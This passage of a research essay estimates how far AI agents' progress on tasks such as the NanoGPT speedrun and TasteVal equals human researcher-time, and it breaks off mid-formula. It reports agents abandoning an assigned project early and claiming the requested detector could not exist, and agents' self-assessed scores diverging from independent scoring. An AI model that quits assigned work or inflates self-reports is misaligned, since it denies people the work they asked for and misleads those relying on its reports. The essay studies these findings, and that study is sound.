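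Cole and colleagues set the top of the scale by estimating the best result current technology allows, and they warn that the scores are not percentages of human capability. A forecaster can't convert 5 or 10 points into researcher-time without knowing how much people gain per doubling on the same tasks.

### The crossing point in dollars

METR compared people and agents by time in RE-Bench because it was simpler, but an hour of an agent's time can cost far more or far less than an hour of a person's, depending on how much the agent thinks and how many experiments it runs. In July 2026 METR proposed comparing them by cost instead, on problems where the aim is to optimise something measurable. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget, in dollars, at which the agent and a human would make the same amount of progress, which is where their two performance curves cross. The agent's costs include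 its tokens and experiment compute. Below that budget the agent makes more progress for the money, and above it people do.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to METR's earlier history of the contest, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Nobody disclosed how much compute those agents used or how many of their attempts failed, so METR couldn't use the records to plot progress against compute and ran its own agents instead.

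For the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model underestimated the hours that the contributors reported, so METR corrected for this and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

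This figure is very rough. METR leaves out the work behind any published papers that contributors borrowed from, as well as about 500 additional hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported.

The cost of a 1% improvement hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to about 1.5. In the law of motion, this means that β was close to zero over that range, though METR doubts that it would stay there over a wider one. The conversion also changes, because the better agents' progress was roughly logarithmic in spending while the human curve was linear. Each doubling of the AI's spending therefore adds a fixed number of human hours instead of multiplying them, so the AI falls behind even faster than in the illustrative example.

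METR started six models from the 78th record and let each spend about $10,000 over several days. It calls the results preliminary. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a horizon of $3,300 and training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 was second, with a horizon of $2,300 and training about 1% faster.

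At 16 hours of human work per 1% speed-up, Opus 4.8's run replaced about 24 hours of work and GPT-5.5's about 16. But some of the changes were too fragile to be useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving about 14 and 8 hours. A $10,000 run therefore replaced one or two days of a person's work. Most of the money went on experiments, which METR thinks its agents ran inefficiently. But METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have found much larger improvements, because the curves had already flattened.

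METR compares this flattening to picking apples. If an agent can make only certain kinds of improvement, it finds those quickly and cheaply, like apples on low branches, and running it again adds little. People can reach higher branches, so they keep making progress after the agent has stopped.

The horizon depends heavily on what the human work costs. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if a person needs only $1,000 for each 1%, and rises to $14,400 if a person needs $10,000. A tenfold increase in the human cost therefore raises the horizon 120-fold. The two models' horizons rise and fall together, so the measure is more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how many researchers they replace.

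An agent's memory can also distort the comparison. METR first tried starting its agents from a record set in November 2024, but some of them knew about improvements people had made since, so METR discarded those runs. Copying a known improvement takes an agent minutes, and a naive conversion would credit the agent with all the hours people had spent discovering it.

METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the NanoGPT contest, though people working with agents may have gained more. The contest is a small part of AI research, with feedback that is unusually precise and easy to get. If agents improve until their returns no longer diminish faster than people's, the curves will stop crossing and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR suggests then reporting the agent's cost for each 1% improvement, as it already does for people.

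### Why accuracy is a poor stand-in for research

RE-Bench and the speedrun measure how good a solution is. Most performance curves instead show accuracy, the share of problems the AI gets right, which is harder to convert into researcher-time.

Accuracy can't go above 100%, so two AIs can both match an expert's score of 98 out of 100 even if one of them can answer far harder questions. Near the top of the scale, a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in human time or to none. Research output has no such limit, since the speedrun's contributors could always look for another 1% improvement.

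Accuracy also averages over problems that the AI finds easy and problems that it can't solve at all. Suppose one AI always solves the same half of a set of problems, while a second has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try. Both score 50%, so a conversion based on accuracy would give them the same human-equivalent time. But if someone can check the answers, the second AI will eventually solve every problem by retrying, while the first will never solve more than half. A research project that depends on a problem in the other half would get no help from the first AI.

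*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) separates these possibilities. The team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. For each problem, they measured whether a model could solve it in at least two of five attempts, how consistently it did so, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more problems on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Most of the rise in the newer models' curves therefore came from problems that earlier models couldn't solve or solved inconsistently, and much less came from doing the same work with fewer tokens.

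Extra tokens helped much more in some subjects than in others. On FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics, raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, or about 3.5 per doubling, though the test used only 12 problems. The gain per doubling was about 1.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, and about 0.03 on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. If people gained the same number of points per doubling of their time on each benchmark, the power in the conversion would be about 100 times larger for mathematics than for medicine.

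The rules of the test also affect the curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. In research, a failed proof or a crashing program may provide that kind of feedback, but a researcher choosing between two project directions usually gets none until much later.

McFadyen and colleagues also gave a model credit from the moment it first submitted a correct answer, even if it later changed that answer, so their curves couldn't fall. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most of the benchmarks. This matters for the conversion because someone relying on the AI's work would have to know which of its answers to keep.

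The test set-up may also cause some of the ceilings. When models got no feedback, 92% to 100% of their attempts on three of the benchmarks ended because they kept repeating essentially the same answer, not because they ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve under their set-up doesn't rule out further gains from better tools or a different way of spending the tokens. A forecaster who treats such a plateau as the AI's ceiling may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

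The horizontal axis can also mislead, because an agent may not use its full budget. In two case studies of open-ended AI research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that both agents stopped after spending less than half of their token budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected its paper again. Plotting that result against the full budget would make the agent's thinking look less valuable than it was.

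Comparing runs that happened to last different lengths of time doesn't solve this. *Into the Unknown* (2026) looked at nine agents attempting research problems from 15 papers and found no evidence that longer runs produced better work. When different agents worked on the same paper, the longer runs tended to score lower. But the slowest agents were also among the weakest, so the comparison mostly reflects differences between agents. *ResearchGym* (2026) tracked progress within each run and found that gains came early and usually levelled off after about nine hours. Much of the later effort went into retries and near-identical experiments. This is better evidence that those agents' curves flattened, but the paper has no human curve for converting agent time into researcher-time.

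An agent may also work differently if it expects to have more time. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight, although most of those runs finished within four. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also found that an agent's score after a given number of hours varied considerably with the total time it had. So an agent's score four hours into an eight-hour run may differ from its score in a four-hour run, and a human-equivalent time calculated from one may be wrong for the other.

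## Whether days of thought can replace months of research

Most of the curves in the previous section cover hours or days of AI work, but the fastest takeoff forecasts need AI systems to get through months of research in that time. The case that they could do it by thinking has four premises:

- A copy can produce a month's worth of thought quickly.
- Its later tokens are worth as much as its early ones.
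- It already has the information it needs.
- It keeps what it learns.

If all four hold, an AI that reasons as well as a researcher could finish a month's project in an afternoon. But even an AI that thinks very fast may have to wait a week for a training run, or may forget what it learned a few days earlier.

### A month of tokens in 96 minutes

If a researcher thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day, a month of 20 working days comes to 20 × 8 × 3,600 = 576,000 tokens. A model running at 100 tokens a second generates that many in 96 minutes.

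One token a second is a low estimate. At 380 words a minute, the rate Denain et al. used, the month comes to 4.8 million tokens, which takes the model 13 hours. Token counts from METR's software tasks give longer times. An AI that needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work needs 16 to 160 million for the month, which takes between 44 hours and 18.5 days. The upper figure is only about a third less than the 28 days, including weekends, that the person takes.

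The premise about speed is therefore fairly safe, unless the AI needs far more tokens than a person does. How many it needs depends on whether it keeps making progress as it thinks longer.

### Diminishing returns against raw speed

In 2024, soon after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, some people argued that such models would make takeoff slower. Performance seemed to rise only with the logarithm of inference compute, so the first AI able to do research would be too expensive to run in large numbers. Developers would also get some warning, because they could give their current model 100 times as much inference compute and see roughly what the next model would be able to do. (Sceptics replied that no amount of inference compute would get GPT-2 through a mathematics competition.)

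One objection to the argument was that AI is very fast. A model that runs around the clock at 100 tokens a second produces 300 times as many tokens in a day as a person who thinks at one token a second for eight hours. If it can solve a hard problem at all, it will probably do so sooner than a person, even if it reasons much less efficiently.

This speed advantage can make up for a lot of inefficiency, but only up to a point. Suppose an AI needs as many tokens as a person for a one-hour task, and the number it needs grows with the square of the task's length. (The conversion in the previous section gives this result if the AI gains half as much as the person from each doubling of time.) For a month's work of 160 hours, the AI needs 160 times as many tokens as the person, or 92 million, which takes it 11 days. For six months' work, it needs 960 times as many tokens and takes more than a year.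 The AI and the person break even at about ten weeks of work, so under these assumptions the AI is slower on longer projects, where its speed would matter most to a forecast.

Another objection was that extra thinking might stop helping. If a problem takes a capable person a month, a less capable person who has failed to solve it in 20 years probably won't solve it in 40. An AI that reasons less well than an expert might stop making progress in the same way, long before it had used up its speed advantage. A defender of the original argument replied that 20 to 40 years is a tiny step on a logarithmic scale, and that comparing 100 months with 10,000 would be fairer. But nobody has thought about a problem for 10,000 months, so human experience can't settle this.

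Measurements since then mostly show individual models levelling off, as on EdgeBench, though newer models level off at a higher level of performance. A flattening curve also doesn't limit progress from better algorithms. If returns to compute are logarithmic, a method that is 100 times more efficient immediately gives the gain that would otherwise take 100 times as much compute. An early AI researcher that is expensive to run might discover such a method. Its later tokens would still contribute less than its earlier ones, but its successors would be much cheaper to run.

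### Why thinking can't replace exploration

Thinking also can't supply facts that nobody has discovered yet. Researchers try things to learn what happens, so their progress depends on how many experiments they run, how well they choose them, and how much they learn from each one. Better thinking helps with the last two. But even a perfect reasoner who had read everything ever published would have to try a new training method to learn how well it worked.

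Thinking for longer before an experiment helps a researcher choose a better one, but the benefit probably falls off sharply because the researcher soon runs out of useful things to work out from what is already known. Further thought becomes worthwhile again after the next result. If this is right, a year of thinking between two experiments would be worth little more than a week. Proponents hold this view tentatively, and nobody has measured how quickly the benefit falls.

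Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, also comes largely from experience. An AI can pick up some of it from papers, textbooks and interviews with experts. But taste goes out of date as a field moves on, so the AI would have to keep learning from new experiments. Copies of an AI can share what they observe, though, and so build up far more experience than any one person could.

How much thinking can replace experiments depends on the problem. A mathematician may have everything needed to prove a theorem before starting, and an engineer can sometimes find a bug just by reading the code. With a good enough simulation, a researcher could replace slow experiments with fast ones. In research on AI models, the experiment is usually a training run whose result nobody can predict accurately.

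### The time in a research month

Suppose a project takes a 20-day research month, and 40% of that time, or 8 days, is unavoidable waiting for experiments. The other 12 days are spent on thinking and other work that AI can speed up. Even if the AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 8 days, so research goes 2.5 times faster. If better thinking also halves the number of experiments needed, the project takes 4 days, and research goes 5 times faster.

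In general,

pace = 1 / ((1 − w)/s + w/m)

where w is the share of time spent waiting, s is how many times faster the other work goes, and m is the factor by which better decisions reduce the waiting. However large s becomes, the pace can't exceed m/w. The table shows the pace when w is 0.4.

| Speed of thinking and other work | Same experiments | Half the experiments | A quarter of the experiments |
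|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 300 times faster | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Instant | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

An AI that thinks 300 times faster than a person does research only slightly faster than one that thinks 10 times faster, if both run the same experiments. The faster AI would do better to spend 30 times as long on each decision. If that halved the number of experiments it needed, its research would go 3.8 times faster than a person's instead of 2.5. So the best use of fast thinking may be to choose experiments more carefully, until more thought stops improving the choice.

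To finish the month's work in two days, the AI would have to run only a quarter of the experiments, however fast it thought. The calculation also assumes that researchers don't think while experiments run. If they do, experiments take up more than 40% of the month, and faster thinking saves less time. More chips could shorten some of the waiting, but how far research labour can replace experiment compute is a separate, disputed question.

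### How many experiments better thinking saves

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to m in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each run gets 40 hours of computation on a single H100 chip. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, only towards an overall limit of 120 hours.

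Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding AI under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needs. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the lower of their final scores is used. If the expert's run ends after 40 hours of chip time and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Because experiments run one at a time, a multiplier of 2 also means the model waits half as long for experiments to finish.

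Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the research month above, combining that multiplier with instant thinking would make research about 5.8 times faster (range 2.9 to 10.9). However, Opus 5.5's final improvement over a naive solution was only 14% larger than the experts'. It matched their results in less than half the chip time but improved little in the remaining time.

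Those runs also took longer than the models' thinking speed would suggest. The median model run lasted 48 hours, while the experts worked for a median of 67 hours. Hours worked aren't quite the same as elapsed time, but the gap between 48 and 67 is small for systems that think so much faster than people. Up to 40 of the 48 hours were spent running the chip.

Comparing a model with a person doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking, so Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. A fourth setting, Super-Think, used maximum effort and made the model keep generating tokens during an experiment until it had written 200,000 or the experiment had finished.

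| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 25.1 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 22.9 | 3.40 |

The multiplier rises at every step, which is some evidence that thought can replace experiments. The intervals are wide mainly because results vary widely between tasks. The table overstates the last step, probably because the figures don't all cover the same tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the settings on the same six tasks, Super-Think was 1.38 times as efficient as maximum effort, at 53% more total cost. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

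If chip time fell by a factor of 1.38, work that took 40 hours would take 29. In the research month, that would raise the maximum speedup from 2.5 times to about 3.5, with a range of 2.2 to 5.5. Halving the experiments would give a fivefold speedup, which is within that range but well above the central estimate. A larger saving would probably need a better model as well as more thought.

With Super-Think, the model often wrote down the result it expected from an experiment and the conditions under which it would stop the run early. It also read more of the literature. It proposed about the same number of experiments but cancelled almost three times as many.

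An AI that could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Guessing that the score wouldn't change gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The models closed about half of the gap between those two figures. They could therefore skip some experiments, but they still had to run many others whose results they couldn't predict.

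TasteVal's tasks also have a clear measure of progress, which many research projects lack, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version. But the drop suggests that careful thought saves fewer experiments when the AI can't tell how well it is doing.

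### Eight days on NanoGPT

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, describes much longer runs. The company had 18 models make 153 attempts at a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. For most models, the company started at least three runs, compared them after about a day, and continued the most promising one.

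| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run in days | Share of gap to human record closed after 24 hours | Share closed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3, better of two set-ups | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 16% | 39% |
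| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 25% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 | 7% | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days. Its progress slowed to about 37 steps a day, but half of its total improvement came after the first day. Muse Spark 1.1 gained almost nothing in the nearly three days it ran after the first day. Results after 24 hours were also a poor guide to the final ranking. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 at that point but finished well behind both.

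These results are noisy. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect continued only the best runs, so the long runs show what a model can do after a good start, and there are no repeats to compare them with.

Fable 5 seems to have spent very little of its 8.7-day run thinking. The results table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* appears to give about 1.1 million output tokens and 811 experiments for that run. A person thinking at one token a second in eight-hour workdays would take almost two months to think that much, while a model generating 100 tokens a second would take about three hours. If the count includes all of the model's reasoning, those three hours are about 1.5% of the run. The model started a new experiment about every 15 minutes on average, so thinking faster would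 hardly have shortened the run.

There is little sign here that more thinking made the experiments more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro apparently wrote 4.6 million tokens, four times as many as Fable 5, and closed only 34% of the gap. That comparison is between different models, but Prime Intellect also tried a few runs of models such as Fable 5 at different levels of reasoning effort, and the results were often close. TasteVal may have found a larger effect because its models could run only about 23 experiments each. It makes sense to think hard about an experiment that uses up a large part of the budget, but it may be better just to run one that takes 15 minutes.

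Some agents used small simulations to avoid wasting a training run. Kimi K3 was testing a new optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the model, and the optimiser was performing terribly. The agent found and fixed a fault using a small test problem. The next training run went much better but still fell short of the existing method, so the agent dropped the idea. Another time, it adjusted a formula until the formula looked almost perfect in simulation, but training with it went slightly worse than before. In both cases, thinking led to a better experiment, but only the training run showed whether the idea worked.

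Prime Intellect doesn't estimate how many hours people spent on the human record, so Fable 5's progress can't be converted into researcher-months. It does cite a related test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. Proportionally, that is at most about two weeks of progress by everyone working on the contest.

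### Keeping what is learnt

Almost all the models in Prime Intellect's runs came up with similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The better models got more out of each experiment. They repeated borderline tests before deciding, and they retested failed ideas after changing other parts of the method, in case those ideas now helped. One late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after a single test, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was bad, and an agent that works this way can run for days and learn very little.

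Even an agent that learns well may lose what it has learnt, because it has to summarise or drop earlier material when its context fills up. The research month comes to 576,000 tokens, almost three times the 200,000 that TasteVal's models could hold at once. This needn't do much harm. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models with much larger contexts did no better than when limited to 200,000 tokens. Their models could also keep notes and reread the reports of earlier experiments.

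But notes help only if the agent learns the right lessons and uses them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites an Epoch AI test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and wrote down what they learnt, but didn't improve.

### Six days on unpublished questions

That study is also one of the closest tests so far of whether an AI can do in days a research project that took people months. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors, who had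 spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed problems with their GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors found a few minor results interesting but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the reasoning and the writing. In the first version of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 for quality and 1 for clarity.

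The agents' early ideas were similar to the original researchers', but the agents gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small tests. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for couldn't exist. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents could have run more experiments to get the information they were missing, but didn't recognise that they needed it.

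AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own review tool never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also forgot instructions as the runs went on, including the page limit. The researchers attributed this forgetting partly to how the agents compressed their context. Forgetting seems less likely to explain the poor research decisions, since the agents made the worst of them in the first day. A software fault also wiped one agent's context 14 times and the other's only 5, but their results didn't clearly differ in quality.

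More reasoning did help somewhat. In trial runs with reasoning turned off, the agents reviewed the literature poorly and wrote even worse papers. The researchers suspect that more reasoning at each step might help further, but they expect that even several more weeks would have produced longer papers with the same faults. When they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

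This evidence comes from only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic restricts its use for frontier AI research. Fable 5 might have done better on these questions, since on NanoGPT it closed twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8 did, though in a longer run. But on NanoGPT it received a score after every training run, while a researcher working on an open question often has to decide what to measure.

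## When a flattening curve favours many short runs

If an agent makes most of its week's progress on the first day, it may be better to stop it after a day and give the remaining compute to fresh copies. If this works, flattening curves are much less of an obstacle to a fast takeoff, because the copies can all run at once. This depends on how quickly returns diminish, both for extra copies and for extra thinking.

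Two simple models show when splitting pays. The numbers in both are illustrative, except where the text attributes them to a source.

### One problem and a perfect checker

Suppose a company has B hours of AI time to spend on one problem, and a perfect checker recognises a correct solution. A run of t hours succeeds with probability p(t). If the company splits its budget into B/t independent runs, it fails only if every run fails, which happens with probability

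(1 − p(t))^(B/t)

This is the same as e^(−B·r), where

r = −ln(1 − p(t))/t

The best run length t is therefore the one that makes r largest. It doesn't depend on the budget B, apart from any hours left over when t doesn't divide B exactly.

Let p be 2% after 1 hour, 20% after 4, 40% after 16 and 50% after 64, with 64 hours to spend in total.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Chance that one run succeeds | r per hour | Chance that at least one succeeds |
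|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64 | 2% | 0.020 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 16 | 20% | 0.056 | 97% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 40% | 0.032 | 87% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 50% | 0.011 | 50% |

Of the three lengths, four-hour runs have the highest chance of success per hour. Quadrupling a run from 1 hour to 4 makes success ten times as likely, but quadrupling it again to 16 only doubles the chance. A run is worth continuing while its current hourly rate of success is above r, its average rate since the start. If the 16 runs happen at the same time, the company also has its answer in 4 hours instead of 64.

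Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1990s, for algorithms whose running time depends on luck. Luby and colleagues proved in 1993 that if you know the distribution of running times, the best policy is to restart every attempt after the same amount of time. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) applied this rule to training a small neural network and calculated that it would cut the expected training time by 40%. According to *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), Luby and Ertel later showed that a fixed cutoff is still best for parallel runs, under certain assumptions.

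Restarting helps only if the time needed to solve a problem varies by chance from run to run. If a problem always takes the same time, stopping early wastes work, and *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) mentions this as a case where a restart strategy can be slower than leaving the algorithm alone. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents and prove that no cutoff is best for every problem. For any cutoff, there could be a problem that always takes one step longer, so that every run stopped at the cutoff fails.

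### The same average curve with different problems

The calculation above assumes that p(t) is the success rate on the problem at hand, but a benchmark's average success rate can include problems that no amount of retrying would solve.

Suppose half the problems are impossible for this model, and its success rates on the other half are double the average: 4%, 40%, 80% and 100%. The average curve is unchanged. Or suppose each problem always takes the model the same amount of time, so that it solves 2% of the problems within an hour, 20% within 4 hours, 40% within 16 and 50% within 64. The average curve is again unchanged. The table shows the chance of solving a randomly chosen problem with 64 hours of AI time.

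| Length of run | All problems equally hard | Half the problems impossible | Each problem takes a fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 46% | 2% |
| 4 hours | 97% | 50% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 87% | 50% | 40% |
| 64 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second column, splitting no longer raises the chance of success, though parallel runs would still finish sooner. In the last column, one long run is clearly best. A forecaster with only the average curve can't tell which column applies, and so can't tell whether to split the budget.

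Real problems differ a lot in difficulty. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts overstates the result, because failures concentrate on the hard problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, whose success rate averages 27% across 128 competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The success rates measured on each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

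Hard problems also make later runs less valuable. On any one problem that the model has some chance of solving, the chance that every run fails falls exponentially with the number of runs. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if enough problems are nearly impossible, the average failure rate across problems falls only as a power of the number of runs. If that power is one half, for example, halving the failure rate takes four times as many runs.

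Finding out which case applies requires running the model repeatedly on the same problems at several run lengths. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed repeated runs at a single length, from five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Success on one attempt was strongly correlated with success on another attempt at the same problem, at about 0.40, and nearly all of that correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. The success rate on any given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

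So the copies in that test failed together because they all found the same problems hard. A different model might help, but perhaps not much. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 across problems between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from another company.

### Moving on to another problem

A failed run is evidence that the problem is hard. In the example where half the problems are impossible, the first 4-hour run on a problem has a 20% chance of success. If it fails, a second run has a 15% chance, and if that fails too, a third has about 11%. A first run on a new problem would still have a 20% chance.

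If the company has plenty of equally valuable problems, it should therefore try each one only once. Sixteen 4-hour runs on different problems solve 3.2 of them on average, compared with 1.3 for 64 one-hour runs, 1.6 for four 16-hour runs and 0.5 for one 64-hour run. These figures are the same for all three sets of problems because the expected number of solutions depends only on the average curve, so in this case the curve does show how long each run should be.

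*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. For a pool of problems and attempts of a given size, the best policy is to try every unsolved problem once before returning to any of them. A company that instead works on each problem until it is solved can use up its budget on the first very hard one.

Some AI research is like this. A team looking for many small improvements in training efficiency doesn't much care which ones it finds. But if one particular problem is holding up everything else, the team can't move on from it. A company that always moves on will also run out of easy problems. The average curve for the remaining problems will be lower and may favour longer runs.

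### When the checker makes mistakes

With an imperfect checker, a company may accept a wrong result even though one of its runs found the right one. Iyengar gives a formula for a company that makes N runs and picks at random from the results that the checker accepts:

chance of a correct choice = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that a run produces a correct result that the checker accepts, and s is the chance that it produces any result the checker accepts, right or wrong. As N grows, the chance of success rises toward a ceiling of a/s, the share of accepted results that are correct.

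In the case where all problems are equally hard, suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also 10% of the wrong ones. With 64 hours in total, the chance of success is now about 17% for 1-hour runs, 71% for 4-hour runs, 80% for 16-hour runs and 50% for a single 64-hour run. The 16-hour runs now do best. The chance of success falls most for 1-hour runs, because the checker accepts about five of their wrong results for every right one.

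The mistakes may also be more common for short runs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that programs that passed a set of tests were more often wrong when weaker models had written them than when stronger models had. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if extra attempts carried no penalty. Short runs may resemble weaker models in this respect, though the study didn't test that.

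Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Bay and Yearick cite a test in which nine different judge models were worth only about two independent votes.

Without a checker, a company could choose the answer that copies of its AI give most often. In Bay and Yearick's data, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. The 45% figure had almost stopped rising after 64 attempts.

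In much of AI research, results come with a score, and the company would keep the highest-scoring one. But the more results it has to choose from, the more likely the best score is partly luck or the result of a bug. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the accuracy of picking the highest-scoring of N answers can keep rising as N grows, or can start to fall, depending on whether right or wrong answers dominate among the very highest scores.

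In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) saw how unreliable scores affected a system of eight agents working on machine-learning competitions. They measured success as the percentile at which a result would rank among human entrants. When the agents scored their own work, the average percentile slipped from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. When a separate program scored every result on the same hidden data, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. An agent that keeps the best of many results needs accurate scores even more than one that makes a few careful attempts.

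### Copies against thinking in a research programme

A research programme usually doesn't end when one run succeeds. Copies work on different parts of it, and each result adds something. A simple model of the rate of progress is

progress = q(m) × (C/m)^λ

C is the compute available for thinking. Each copy does an amount of thinking m, measured in multiples of the smallest useful amount, so m is at least 1 and the number of copies is C/m. λ is the parallel exponent from the law of motion, and q(m) is the quality of each copy's decisions.

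If each copy thinks 1% longer, there are about 1% fewer copies, which slows progress by λ per cent. But better decisions speed it up by the elasticity of q, the percentage rise in quality from 1% more thinking. So thinking longer speeds up progress overall as long as the elasticity of q is greater than λ.

Take q = 1 + 0.25 ln m, a curve that flattens steadily. Thinking ten times longer raises quality from 1 to about 1.6, and thinking 100 times longer raises it to about 2.2. The elasticity is

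0.25/(1 + 0.25 ln m)

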